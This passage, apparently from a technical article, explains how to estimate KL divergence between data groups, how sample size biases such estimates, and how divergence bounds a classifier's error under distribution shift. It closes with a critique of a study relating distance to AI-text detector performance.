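When divergence is estimated by fitting a Gaussian to each group, even a group drawn at random from the training distribution has an estimated divergence above zero. With five features, the estimate averages about 0.14 nats for a group of 70 examples and 0.03 for a group of 340. With 21 features, these averages rise to 1.8 and 0.37. If a group has no more examples than features, its covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the estimate is infinite.

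The formula also misses any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged. Hartung and Khatova (2024), in *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models*, fitted a Gaussian to the ages, weights and heights of 6,230 Americans. The data and the fitted Gaussian had matching means and covariances, so the Gaussian formula would give a divergence of almost zero. An estimator that makes no Gaussian assumption gave 1.12 nats, mostly because the combined data for children and adults do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

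### Nearest-neighbour distances

The estimator that Hartung and Khatova used replaces counts with distances. Where a population is dense, its members are close together. For each example in the group, the tester finds the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour in the group and the distance ν to its k-th nearest neighbour in the source. With n examples in the group and M in the source,

KL(group‖source) ≈ (d/n) Σ ln(ν/ε) + ln(M/(n − 1))

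Suppose there are two features, 101 examples in the group and 10,000 in the source. For one group example, the nearest neighbour in the group is 0.5 away and the nearest in the source is 0.1 away. Its term is 2 ln(0.1/0.5) + ln(10,000/100) ≈ 1.39, which is ln 4, so the group is about four times as dense as the source at that point after adjusting for sample size. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, explain that a small k lowers the bias but makes the estimate noisier, and suggest values such as 3, 5 or 10.

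The method assumes continuous features whose density changes smoothly. It fails on duplicate records because the distance between them is zero, which has no finite logarithm, and loan records with mostly categorical features contain many duplicates. For mixed data, Hartung and Khatova estimate the divergence of the numerical features separately within each category, average the results, and add the divergence of the category frequencies. This works for one or two categorical features, but sixteen would split a group of 70 into subgroups too small for their records to have neighbours.

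The bias shrinks slowly when there are many features. For distributions with sharp boundaries, Zhao and Lai prove that it falls roughly as the smaller sample size to the power −1/d, where d is the number of features, and their simulations for d = 1, 2 and 3 agree closely. Halving the bias takes twice the data with one feature and eight times the data with three, and would take about two million times the data with 21. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. The smaller sample is almost always the group, so a larger source sample doesn't help.

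Li and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour estimators on Gaussian data with 4 to 50 dimensions and 100 to 50,000 points. In four dimensions, the best estimator became reliable at about 5,000 points, far more than most hospitals or supply chains could provide. All the estimators became less stable as the number of dimensions rose.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. In *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026) created two classes of black-and-white images with a known divergence between them. One class had a white row and the other a white column, and some pixels in both were flipped at random. The estimates were reliable for images 6 to 15 pixels on a side. They were too low for larger images, probably because neighbours in high dimensions are far away, so the estimator averages each density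 over a wide region and blurs the differences. For smaller images, the estimates became extremely large, probably because of the many ties. Aksoy and colleagues also warn of an upward bias when data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features, as when one feature is the sum of two others.

The tester can easily remove one cause of error by sampling only n − 1 examples from the source, so that each group example has the same number of possible neighbours in both samples. With no shift, ε and ν then have the same distribution and the estimate averages zero, whatever the number of features. This discards most of the source, but repeating the calculation with different source samples recovers some of the lost precision.

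### A classifier that separates source from group

The fourth method, which Polo and colleagues used, computes the density ratio from the odds given by a second classifier. *Conditional deep surrogate models for stochastic, high-dimensional, and multi-fidelity systems* (2019) derives this conversion from Bayes' rule and points out that it needs no formula for either distribution. The method also handles categories and numbers together. But it assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which is a stronger requirement than getting most labels right.

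With this method, the direction of the size effect depends on which examples the tester averages over. Suppose nothing has shifted, the source is large, and the classifier is a logistic regression with d features, trained on n examples from the group. The classifier will still fit chance differences between the group and the source. These make the average estimate about d/(2n) on the training examples and about −d/(2n) on new examples from the same group, where the differences do not recur. With 21 features and 70 training examples from the group, the estimate is about 0.15 nats too high or 0.15 nats too low. Averaging over held-out examples is safer because it doesn't indicate shifts that aren't there, but it makes small groups look closer to the source, the opposite of the bias in counts. It also requires setting aside part of an already small group.

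Large shifts cause a different problem. If a line separates the two samples perfectly, a logistic regression can always improve its fit by becoming more confident, so its estimated ratios grow without limit. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives the example of two bell curves centred at m and −m, where the correct weight on the single feature is 2m but the fitted weight goes to infinity. According to *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025), a related method that fits the density ratio directly has no finite solution when the mean of the first sample lies outside the region enclosed by the points of the second. For KL(source‖group), the second sample is the group. If the data are symmetric and have five features, a group of 11 points fails to enclose the source mean 38% of the time.

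*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers typically give good estimates when the true divergence is below about 20 nats and often give severely wrong ones above that. In its experiments, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The paper addresses this by building a chain of intermediate distributions and estimating the density ratio between each neighboring pair. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier in the chain is trained on one region and then applied to another, which adds errors. It trains a single classifier on all the distributions instead. Tabular data such as loan records will rarely reach 20 nats, but raw images can.

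Theoretical guarantees for neural network estimates of KL divergence are limited. In *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, Foss (2025) observes that earlier proofs show that accurate networks exist, but not that training will find them. Foss proves a guarantee for a simple network with random hidden weights. One part of its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving that part takes eight times as much data.

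### Removing the effect of size

A tester can draw subsamples of the same size from every group and average the estimates over many draws. The bias is then similar for all groups and mostly cancels in the ranking. But the subsamples can be no larger than the smallest group. If that group has 11 loans, every estimate in the 50-cell example has an error of up to 1.65 nats, and real differences of a few tenths of a nat are hard to see. Repeated draws reduce the noise for a group of 340 but not for the group of 11, which has only one possible subsample.

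Another remedy keeps all the data. For each group, the tester draws many random samples of the group's size from the source, estimates their divergence from the source with the same estimator, and subtracts the average from the group's estimate. This works with any of the four estimators, and the spread of the samples' estimates shows how large an estimate can arise by chance. For 70 loans in 50 cells, about 5% of random samples would have estimates above 0.52 nats. Agrawal proves a limit that needs no simulation, but it is much more conservative, at 0.97 nats.

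Unless all groups have the same size, it is better to subtract the baseline than to divide by it as Guan and Zhou did. Suppose two groups both have a true divergence of 0.20 nats. The estimate for a group of 70 is about 0.61, or 1.5 times its baseline of 0.41. For a group of 340, it is about 0.27, or 3.7 times its baseline of 0.07. Dividing makes the larger group look much more distant, while subtracting gives 0.20 for both.

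The baseline can also mislead, because it measures the bias for samples from the source, and a shifted group may have a different bias. For example, a group of 70 loans spread evenly over only ten of the 50 cells has a true divergence of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats and a bias of only about 0.07, because it uses so few cells. Its measured divergence would average about 1.68, and subtracting the baseline of 0.41 gives 1.27, which is about a third of a nat too low. Using the formula (K − 1)/(2n) instead of simulated samples is quicker but less accurate in small groups. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that estimates computed from counts and corrected by such formulas still perform worse than the best possible estimator.

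To choose k for nearest-neighbour estimates, Aksoy and colleagues repeatedly split one dataset into two random halves and estimate the divergence between them. They keep the k whose average estimate is nearest to zero. This checks the estimator only where the true divergence is zero, and they claim no guarantee for larger shifts.

A minimum group size limits the bias. To keep (K − 1)/(2n) at or below 0.05 nats with 50 cells, a group needs at least 490 examples. None of the 80 supply chains is that large. This minimum applies only to the divergence estimate on the horizontal axis, and scoring the classifier on a group has its own requirements. Any minimum also excludes small groups, which may be the unfamiliar populations that the test was meant to examine.

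Using fewer or broader features lowers the number of examples needed. Merging the 50 cells into ten reduces the average error for an unshifted group of 70 from 0.41 to 0.07 nats. Merging never increases the true divergence, but it can hide a real shift, such as borrowers moving between two types of guarantee that the tester has combined.

A tester can also treat the features as independent, estimate one divergence for each, and add the estimates. Sixteen features with four categories each have more than four billion combinations, but taken separately they have only 16 × 3 = 48 free frequencies, which gives a bias of about 0.34 nats at n = 70. Li and colleagues used this approach on simulated data with 25 weakly correlated features and 10,000 points, and their KL-based procedure for counting clusters still found the correct number. The sum misses changes in how features combine, such as poor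 credit ratings becoming more common among loans without a guarantor. It also counts the same shift twice if two features record nearly the same thing.

Even a corrected estimate is noisy. In the 50-cell example, two groups of 70 with true divergences of 0.10 and 0.20 nats would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in five. In a test on real data, Hartung and Khatova split records of 145 mice in half, fitted a model to one half and estimated the other half's divergence from the model, using eight features. For one of their better models, the estimate was 1.96 nats, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 2.77.

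Bootstrapping the ranks shows how much of the order is reliable. The tester resamples the examples within every group, estimates the divergences again, ranks the groups, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. A group that is always among the ten most distant can be treated as distant, but one whose rank varies from 5th to 60th can't. Resampling adds a second round of sampling error, which inflates count-based estimates again, most of all in small groups, so the tester must apply a size correction in every round. Nearest-neighbour estimates can't use ordinary resampling because it creates duplicates. Hartung and Khatova instead draw smaller samples without replacement, of about n^(2/3) examples, and rescale the spread. For a group of 70, that means samples of 17. Neither method can reveal a bias that affects every round equally.

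### Many small groups or a few large ones

With a fixed amount of target data, more groups means fewer examples in each. Dividing 5,632 loans into 80 equal groups gives about 70 loans per group, and dividing them into 16 gives 352. Using 80 groups puts five times as many points on the curve, but each point's horizontal position is less certain.

This uncertainty also flattens the curve of performance against divergence. Suppose that true divergences average 0.15 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across groups, and that performance falls linearly as divergence rises. With 70 loans per group and 50 cells, the random error in each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.09 nats, even after subtracting the average bias. A line fitted through the points would have about half the true slope. With 352 loans per group and the same true spread, it would have about nine-tenths of the true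 slope.

Merging groups usually reduces the true spread of divergence among them. Combining random sets of five cuts the standard deviation of their average divergence by more than half, and the divergence of the pooled data can be lower than that average because opposite shifts cancel. Merging works better when the groups are alike, such as supply chains in the same industry or hospitals with the same scanner. The tester should choose these combinations before looking at the estimates. The groups with the highest estimated divergences tend to have the largest upward errors, so pooling them will produce a group that looks farther from the training distribution than it is, unless the tester measures it again on new data.

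## How far accuracy can fall at a given KL divergence

A degradation curve covers only the groups that the tester has, and the classifier may do worse on data from the next hospital or supply chain than on any of them. The tester can also calculate the highest error rate that any group at a given KL divergence could have. Under covariate shift, this calculation requires only the classifier's error rate on source data held back from training.

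### The bound on the error rate

The calculation uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't make two populations easier to tell apart. If a tester replaces every loan record with a summary, such as its credit rating, the KL divergence between group and source can't rise, because any difference between the two sets of summaries was already present in the records.

To apply this to a classifier, suppose that someone stamps each input "wrong" or "right", with the probability that the classifier is wrong or right about it. Under covariate shift these probabilities are the same in source and target, so adding the stamps leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Now discard everything except the stamps, which can only lower the divergence. What remains is a distribution over two categories, with shares e and 1 − e, where e is the error rate. Writing e_t for the target's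 error rate and e_s for the source's,

e_t ln(e_t/e_s) + (1 − e_t) ln[(1 − e_t)/(1 − e_s)] ≤ KL(target‖source)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove the general version, which holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. For a classifier with a source error of 10%, the bound gives these minimum divergences:

| Target error | Least KL(target‖source), in nats |
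|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105 |
| 5% | 0.017 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.044 |
| 30% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 0.511 |
| 100% | 2.30 |

The smallest KL divergence that produces 20% error comes from giving every misclassified input 2.25 times the weight of every correctly classified one and changing nothing else. Any further difference between the group and the source increases the divergence without adding errors.

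The table also shows the range of possible error at a given divergence. At 0.05 nats, the error can be anywhere from about 2% to 21%, and at 0.2 nats, anywhere from zero to 33%. KL divergence therefore limits how much the error can change, but doesn't determine the size or direction of the change.

Many classifiers can't reach the bound, because covariate shift changes how often each input appears but not how predictable its label is. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of one half of the source inputs and 18% of the other half, and every input within a half is equally likely to be misclassified. Its average error is 10%. The bound allows the error to rise to 14% at a KL divergence of only 0.008 nats, but a group with that error must draw three quarters of its inputs from the harder half, which requires a divergence of at least 0.131 nats. No covariate shift can push the error above 18%.

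The inequality also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence behind an observed drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues' random forest missed 37% of defaulters in the validation data and 71% in the ten most distant supply chains. Whether the forest misses a defaulter depends only on that borrower's features, so the KL divergence between the two groups' feature distributions must be at least 0.24 nats, whatever kind of shift occurred. This figure is uncertain because of sampling error. If the ten chains are of average size, the 95% interval for the share missed in them extends down to about 61%, which would require only 0.12 nats.

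### Concept shift and the KL of inputs and labels

The bound fails under concept shift if the tester computes the KL divergence from the inputs alone. Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of loan, and a change in repayment rules raises this to 20% while the same kinds of borrower keep applying. The KL divergence of the inputs is zero, so the bound would permit no change in error, yet the error has doubled. Changes of this kind can be severe. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in gene-perturbation data, a model's rank correlation with its target fell from 0.44 to 0.01 on cells measured five days later.

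The bound holds again, for every kind of shift, if the tester uses the divergence of inputs and labels together. This divergence splits into two parts:

KL(inputs and labels) = KL(inputs) + average KL(labels given the input)

The second part is an average over the target inputs. In the loan example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.044 nats, which equals the minimum for an error of 20%. If an input's label was certain in the source and differs in the target, the second part is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error.

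Measuring the second part requires target labels, and a tester who has those can count the errors directly. The joint bound is therefore more useful for reasoning about possible shifts than for predicting the error of a particular group. Other error bounds also use separate terms for the two kinds of change. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that the term for changed labels in one such bound has no definite value when the target contains inputs that the source lacks, because the source doesn't determine their labels.

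### Features that the classifier ignores

A feature that the classifier ignores, like the make of scanner in the earlier example, can add to the KL divergence without changing the predictions. Suppose half the source loans come from each of two bank branches, the classifier doesn't use the branch, and a group comes entirely from the second branch. If the loans are otherwise alike, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. For a source error of 10%, the bound allows an error of up to 58% on the group, but the actual error is still 10%. The bound is correct but far too loose, because it also covers classifiers whose errors all come from the second branch, which can't happen when the classifier ignores the branch.

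*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) repeats a similar criticism of the simplest bound in domain adaptation. That bound allows the set of misclassified inputs to be any set, although the form of the classifier may rule out most sets.

Leaving features the classifier ignores out of the divergence tightens the bound, but the bound is then guaranteed only if the label doesn't depend on those features once the others are known. If borrowers at the second branch default more often than borrowers with identical records at the first, dropping the branch turns a covariate shift into a concept shift, and the group's error can change even though the divergence of the remaining features is zero.

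*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) develops a detector of harmful shift for models of tabular data. Some of the shifts in its experiments on income and diabetes-readmission data do not harm accuracy. The detector therefore uses the measure of distance only to confirm that a shift has occurred, and adds a second signal that directly estimates the change in accuracy.

### The smallest shift that causes a given loss

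Instead of fixing a divergence and asking for the worst error, a tester can fix an unacceptable error and ask for the smallest divergence that could produce it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this divergence the stability of a system. For a cost R with source distribution P and a threshold y, it is

I(y) = the smallest KL(Q‖P) for which the average of R under Q is at least y

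The search over all distributions Q reduces to a search for one number, λ:

I(y) = the maximum over λ of [λy − ln E(e^(λR))]

Here E is the average over the source. To estimate I(y), the tester replaces E with an average over a sample of source examples, so the method needs no target data or density estimate. The worst distribution weights each example in proportion to e^(λR). If R is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the source error is 10% and the threshold is 20%, then λ is 0.81, e^λ is 2.25 and the stability is 0.044 nats, as in the table above. With 1,000 held-out source examples, the uncertainty in the 10% figure alone means the stability could be anywhere from about 0.027 to 0.069 nats.

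Estimation is harder when losses have no upper limit, because the estimate for a high threshold depends on rare, very large losses. Namkoong and colleagues study losses with tails like those of a Gamma distribution. Halving the estimation error takes about four times the data if the threshold is below twice that distribution's mean, and about sixteen times if it is four times the mean. They prove that no estimator can do much better.

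For a plain error rate, stability against every possible shift depends only on the source error, so two classifiers with the same source error always get the same value. Namkoong and colleagues obtain a more informative measure by limiting what may shift. Using a US health survey, they trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. The models used 396 features, but only ten core variables, such as health status, employment and Medicaid enrolment, could change in frequency. The relation of everything else to those ten stayed fixed. The threshold was an error of 44%, about three times the models' test error.

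| Model | Test error | Stability, any shift | Stability, ten variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The third column is calculated from the test errors using the bound, and the last gives the published values. Only the last column shows a clear difference between the models, and by that measure LightGBM, which has the lowest test error, is the least stable. Survey data up to 2018 supported this, as LightGBM's performance fell substantially in later years while that of the other two models held steady. Namkoong and colleagues traced the fall to LightGBM's heavy reliance on the number of home visits by health professionals, which had shifted a great deal.

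The later data didn't support the rest of the ranking. Logistic regression has a much higher stability than the random forest, but the two did about equally well. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The restricted version also needs an extra model to estimate how the error rate varies with the ten variables. If that model misses a subgroup in which errors are common, the classifier will look more stable than it is.

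### Shifts that overturn a conclusion

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how small a shift could reverse a statistical finding, such as a positive effect of a treatment. For a quantity θ whose sign carries the finding, the s-value is

s = the largest value of e^(−KL(P‖P₀)) among distributions P for which θ is zero

where P₀ is the source. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift could remove the effect. If θ is the average of a variable Z, then s is the minimum over λ of E(e^(λZ)), which the tester again estimates from source data alone. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning. A value of 0.6 corresponds to 0.511 nats, the same shift that could raise an error rate from 10% to 50%.

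The s-value can measure the stability of a finding that one classifier is more accurate than another. Suppose classifier A alone is right on 8% of source examples, B alone is right on 5%, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong, so A leads by three percentage points. The s-value of this lead is 0.87 + 2√(0.08 × 0.05) ≈ 0.9965, so a shift of 0.0035 nats could erase it. A larger test set would make the lead more statistically significant but not more stable, because the s-value measures sensitivity to a change in the population, not to sampling error.

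Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define a directional s-value, in which only chosen variables shift, much like the ten core variables in the health survey. They illustrate both versions on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same regression slope (0.5) and p-value.

| Dataset | s-value, any shift | s-value, shift in the input only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
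| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second dataset, the points follow a curve that rises and then falls, so giving more weight to inputs on the falling side brings the slope to zero. In the fourth dataset, a single distant point determines the slope. The slope's s-value of 0 indicates perfect stability, but one new measurement elsewhere could change the slope completely.

A finite KL(P‖P₀) allows only changes in the frequency of inputs that the source already contains. If a new scanner makes every image slightly darker than any in the source, no reweighting of source images can reproduce the change. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the worst case alter inputs as well as reweight them, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the original input and the altered one. For a plain error rate, the calculation uses the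 smallest alteration to each input that would make the classifier misclassify it. The tester has to set the relative penalties for altering and reweighting, and if the penalty for altering is infinite, the measure reduces to the earlier ones. *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) likewise uses a penalty for altering data to find the smallest shift that would split or merge clusters.

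### Whether the worst case ever occurs

The main objection to all these measures is that real populations don't change in the way that most harms a particular classifier. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example where the shift changes who gets a laboratory test. Once the permitted shift is large enough, the worst case is a hospital that always tests healthy patients and never tests sick ones. The paper instead defines the permitted shifts by a few adjustable parameters, which experts can check for plausibility.

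*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) used 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments, and predicted each site's result from another's. Intervals based on the worst case within a KL limit contained the actual result about as often as intended, but they were much wider than necessary. Intervals calculated by assuming that only participants' characteristics shifted were too narrow. The differences between sites looked like the sum of many small random changes.

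A random change in the data usually does much less harm than the worst-case change of the same size. Suppose the source consists of 100 equally common pieces, and the classifier is either always right or always wrong on each. If its error is 10%, the worst-case change at 0.044 nats adds ten percentage points. A random change of the same size, in which the pieces' frequencies vary independently, typically moves the error by about one point and is about as likely to lower it as to raise it. For small shifts, the typical change in error is the worst-case change divided by the square root of the number of pieces.

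Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like these, where every site tried to follow the same protocol. They say random change may be a poor model when, for example, a study of university students is followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people. Large reversals do occur in real data. Gupta and Rothenhäusler examined an experiment in which job training raised yearly earnings by an average of 820 dollars, and found that shifts in age, education or earlier earnings could turn that gain into a loss. When they divided the participants into two subsets that earlier researchers had defined, they estimated a gain of 1,637 dollars in one and a loss of 848 dollars in the other.

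### Worst-case and observed curves together

A worst-case curve can be computed before any target population exists and covers groups that nobody has sampled, but it doesn't predict how far accuracy will actually fall. An observed degradation curve shows how accuracy changed for particular groups under the shifts they underwent, including any concept shift. Even if the observed curve is flat, accuracy may still fall on the next group. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a similar gap in the theory of robust training, where existing guarantees cover either no shift or the adversarial worst case, and develops bounds for particular target populations.

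*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers stability measures, which fix a threshold, easier to interpret than worst-case errors at a fixed divergence, because the tester doesn't have to specify the size of the shift in advance. But the result is still in nats, and someone has to judge whether a shift of, say, 0.64 nats is likely. Observed groups can help with that judgment, even without labels. If 80 supply chains rarely lie more than 0.2 nats from the source, a model that needs a shift of 0.64 nats to fail has a comfortable margin against similar shifts. The comparison requires the same features and the same direction of KL, and estimates for small groups need a correction for size. Without it, an unshifted group of 70 loans in the earlier 50-cell example has an average estimated divergence of 0.41 nats, enough for the bound to permit an error of 45%.

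Plotting both curves on the same axes can also reveal concept shift. Suppose the source error is 10% and a large group has a divergence of 0.05 nats and an error of 30%. Covariate shift alone can raise the error to at most 21% at that divergence. Unless the divergence estimate is much too low, the relation between the measured inputs and the label must have changed. An error below the limit doesn't show whether concept shift occurred, because a moderate concept shift can produce the same error as a covariate shift.

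## AI-text detectors and image classifiers: which distance tracks performance

A bound limits how much the error can change at a given KL divergence, but it doesn't show whether distant groups are harder in practice. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) studied this for AI-text detectors, which classify a text as human-written or machine-generated. Unexpectedly, they found a weak tendency for the detectors' performance to fall less when a language model's text was farther from the training data.

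### Five detectors and five unfamiliar language models

Baidya and colleagues took five existing language networks (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DistilBERT and DeBERTa) and trained them further to tell human answers from ChatGPT answers, using the 23,363 pairs in the HC3 dataset. Five other language models then wrote 200 answers each for HC3 and for a second question-and-answer dataset, ELI5. The detectors had to distinguish these from human answers without retraining.

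To measure distance, Baidya and colleagues used DeBERTa to convert each text into a list of numbers. They reduced the lists to the 64 dimensions in which the data varied most, and treated each model's lists as a Gaussian distribution. They then computed the KL divergence of the new model's distribution from ChatGPT's, written KL(group‖source) above, and two other distances, Wasserstein-2 and Fréchet, defined below.

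They compared distance with the fall in AUROC using Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If distance made detection harder, the correlations would be positive.

| Dataset | Correlation with KL | p-value | Correlation with Wasserstein-2 or Fréchet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | −0.298 | 0.148 | −0.369 | 0.070 |
| ELI5 | −0.443 | 0.027 | −0.322 | 0.117 |

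The next table gives the falls in AUROC on HC3. Negative numbers are gains, and dashes mark combinations that the published table omits.

| Text from | KL | Wasserstein-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.471 | 0.682 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.085 | −0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.741 | 0.633 | 0.033 | – | – | 0.080 | – |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.019 | 0.934 | 0.006 | 0.019 | – | – | −0.026 |
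| Llama-2-13B | 1.105 | 0.822 | −0.003 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.015 | 0.808 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.053 | −0.045 |

Llama-3.1-8B is more than four times as far from ChatGPT by KL as Qwen2.5-1.5B is, but four of the five detectors lost less AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's text than on Qwen2.5-1.5B's. Chance is unlikely to explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B's text was difficult. BERT's AUROC was 0.917 (95% interval 0.887 to 0.943) on that text and 0.969 (0.952 to 0.984) on Llama-2-13B's.

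### Twenty-five pairs but only five distances

The link between distance and performance is much less certain than the differences between language models. The p-values match those that 25 independent points would give, one for each pairing of a detector with a language model. But each dataset has only five distinct KL values, each shared by five points. If a model's text is hard to detect for some reason unrelated to distance, all five detectors may do badly on it, and those five results count as separate evidence in the test.

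A permutation test can allow for the repetition by reassigning the five distances among the five language models. There are 120 ways to do this, and reversing the order of the distances always gives an equally strong correlation of the opposite sign. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/120, or 0.017. To reach the 5% level, the real assignment's correlation would have to be among the six strongest of the 120.

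BERT has a complete set of results on HC3, and they correlate with KL at −0.7. With five points, correlations at least this strong arise by chance 23% of the time. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B also fit the trend poorly. Averaged over the five detectors, AUROC rose by 0.006 on Llama-2-13B text and fell by 0.009 on Llama-3.1-8B text, although the Llama-3.1-8B text is nearly twice as far away.

The one significant p-value, 0.027, also comes from a set of several tests. The Fréchet distance is the square of Wasserstein-2 here, so both give the same ranking and count as one test. This leaves four separate correlations, and multiplying 0.027 by four to correct for multiple tests gives 0.11.

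Pooling the detectors can also hide a real relation, because each detector has its own baseline. DeBERTa, for example, appears to do better on text from every unfamiliar model listed than on text from ChatGPT. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-1.5B text was 0.923, a gain of 0.046 over an implied baseline of 0.877. But Baidya and colleagues took the baselines from samples of 200 texts, and on the full test data all five detectors scored at least 0.994. Compared with the full-data score, DeBERTa's gain becomes a loss of at least 0.071. Changing a detector's baseline doesn't change how the language models rank for that detector, but it does change the pooled ranking, which the correlations depend on.

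A stronger test would use more language models and average each model's fall in performance across detectors, so that each model contributed one point. A correlation of −0.44 would need about 20 models to be significant at the 5% level.

### Estimating KL from 200 texts

A Gaussian fitted to a small sample looks distant from the training distribution even without a shift, as with the loan groups. For 200 texts in 64 dimensions, this bias is 5.4 nats by the approximate formula given earlier and about 6 by a more exact calculation. All the published KL values on HC3 are between 0.47 and 2.02, so they can't be ordinary estimates from 200 texts with full covariance matrices, although the paper gives the formula for such estimates.

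Several adjustments could produce smaller values. If the calculation ignored correlations between dimensions, the bias would be about 0.32 nats, or two thirds of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 0.471. Adding a constant to every variance would also lower the estimates, but it would understate real shifts in the dimensions that vary least. The calculation could also have divided the total by the number of dimensions, in which case 0.471 would represent a total of 30 nats. The bias is similar for all five language models because each wrote the same number of texts, so it doesn't much affect their order. The choice of adjustment can change the order because each adjustment weights the same shifts differently.

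### Distance from ChatGPT and distance from human text

A detector fails when machine text looks human, and distance from ChatGPT doesn't measure that. Baidya and colleagues suggest that the language models nearest to ChatGPT are the easiest to confuse with it, but confusing Qwen's text with ChatGPT's should do no harm, since the correct label for both is "machine-generated".

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for human texts and 2 for ChatGPT texts. Its AUROC is 0.92. If a new model's texts average either 1 or 3, with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence between their scores and ChatGPT's is 0.5 nats. But the detector's AUROC is 0.76 when the average is 1 and 0.98 when it is 3. If Qwen's text differs slightly from ChatGPT's in the direction of human writing, and Llama-3.1's differs a lot in some other direction, Qwen's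 will be harder to detect even though it is closer to ChatGPT's.

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) uses a measure that includes human text. For each linguistic feature, it measures how much the difference between human and AI texts changes from the training data to the test data. For some features, this change was correlated with lower accuracy. In the example above, such a measure would separate the two new models, because the gap between human and AI text widens from 2 to 3 for one and narrows to 1 for the other.

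Accuracy can also rise with distance when the groups differ in how hard they are to classify. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, ran over 42,000 experiments in which they retrained image networks on labelled data from a new dataset. When both the images and the classes changed, the networks tended to be more accurate on datasets farther from the original. Sorkhei and colleagues suggest this is because distance ignores the complexity of the task and the design of the network. Distance predicted accuracy better when they kept the task and the network the same and changed only the style of the images. Retraining differs from testing a fixed classifier, but comparing tasks of unequal difficulty can mislead in both cases.

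### Other distances between groups

Wasserstein-2 is based on the cost of turning one distribution into the other. If moving a piece of probability costs the square of the distance it travels, Wasserstein-2 is the square root of the lowest possible average cost. For two Gaussians,

W₂² = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + tr(C_P + C_Q − 2(C_P^½ C_Q C_P^½)^½)

with m, C and tr as in the Gaussian formula for KL. With one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

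The Fréchet distance between two Gaussians is the same quantity, but many studies, including the one on detectors, report it without taking the square root. Image researchers often compute it from the features of the Inception network and call the result the Fréchet Inception Distance.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel, a function k that measures the similarity of two examples. Its square is

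MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E is an average, x and x′ are independent draws from one population, and y and y′ are independent draws from the other. It is large when examples resemble their own population more than the other one. If k simply multiplies matching features and adds the results, MMD is the distance between the two means and misses every other difference. Other kernels, such as one that decays with distance like a bell curve, can detect any difference between two distributions, but the width of the curve affects the result.

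Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with M, the equal mixture of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is never infinite, because M has nonzero probability wherever P or Q does. In the earlier guarantor example, it is 0.007 nats for the 70/30 group, 0.075 for the 100/0 group and 0.086 for the 40/60 group. This is the same order as KL(group‖source) gives, and the value for the 100/0 group is finite, whereas KL(source‖group) is infinite for that group.

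| Measure | Symmetric | If the data don't overlap | If a feature changes units |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | No | Infinite | Unchanged |
| Jensen-Shannon | Yes | ln 2 ≈ 0.693, however far apart | Unchanged |
| Wasserstein-2 and Fréchet | Yes | Finite, and grows with the gap | Changes |
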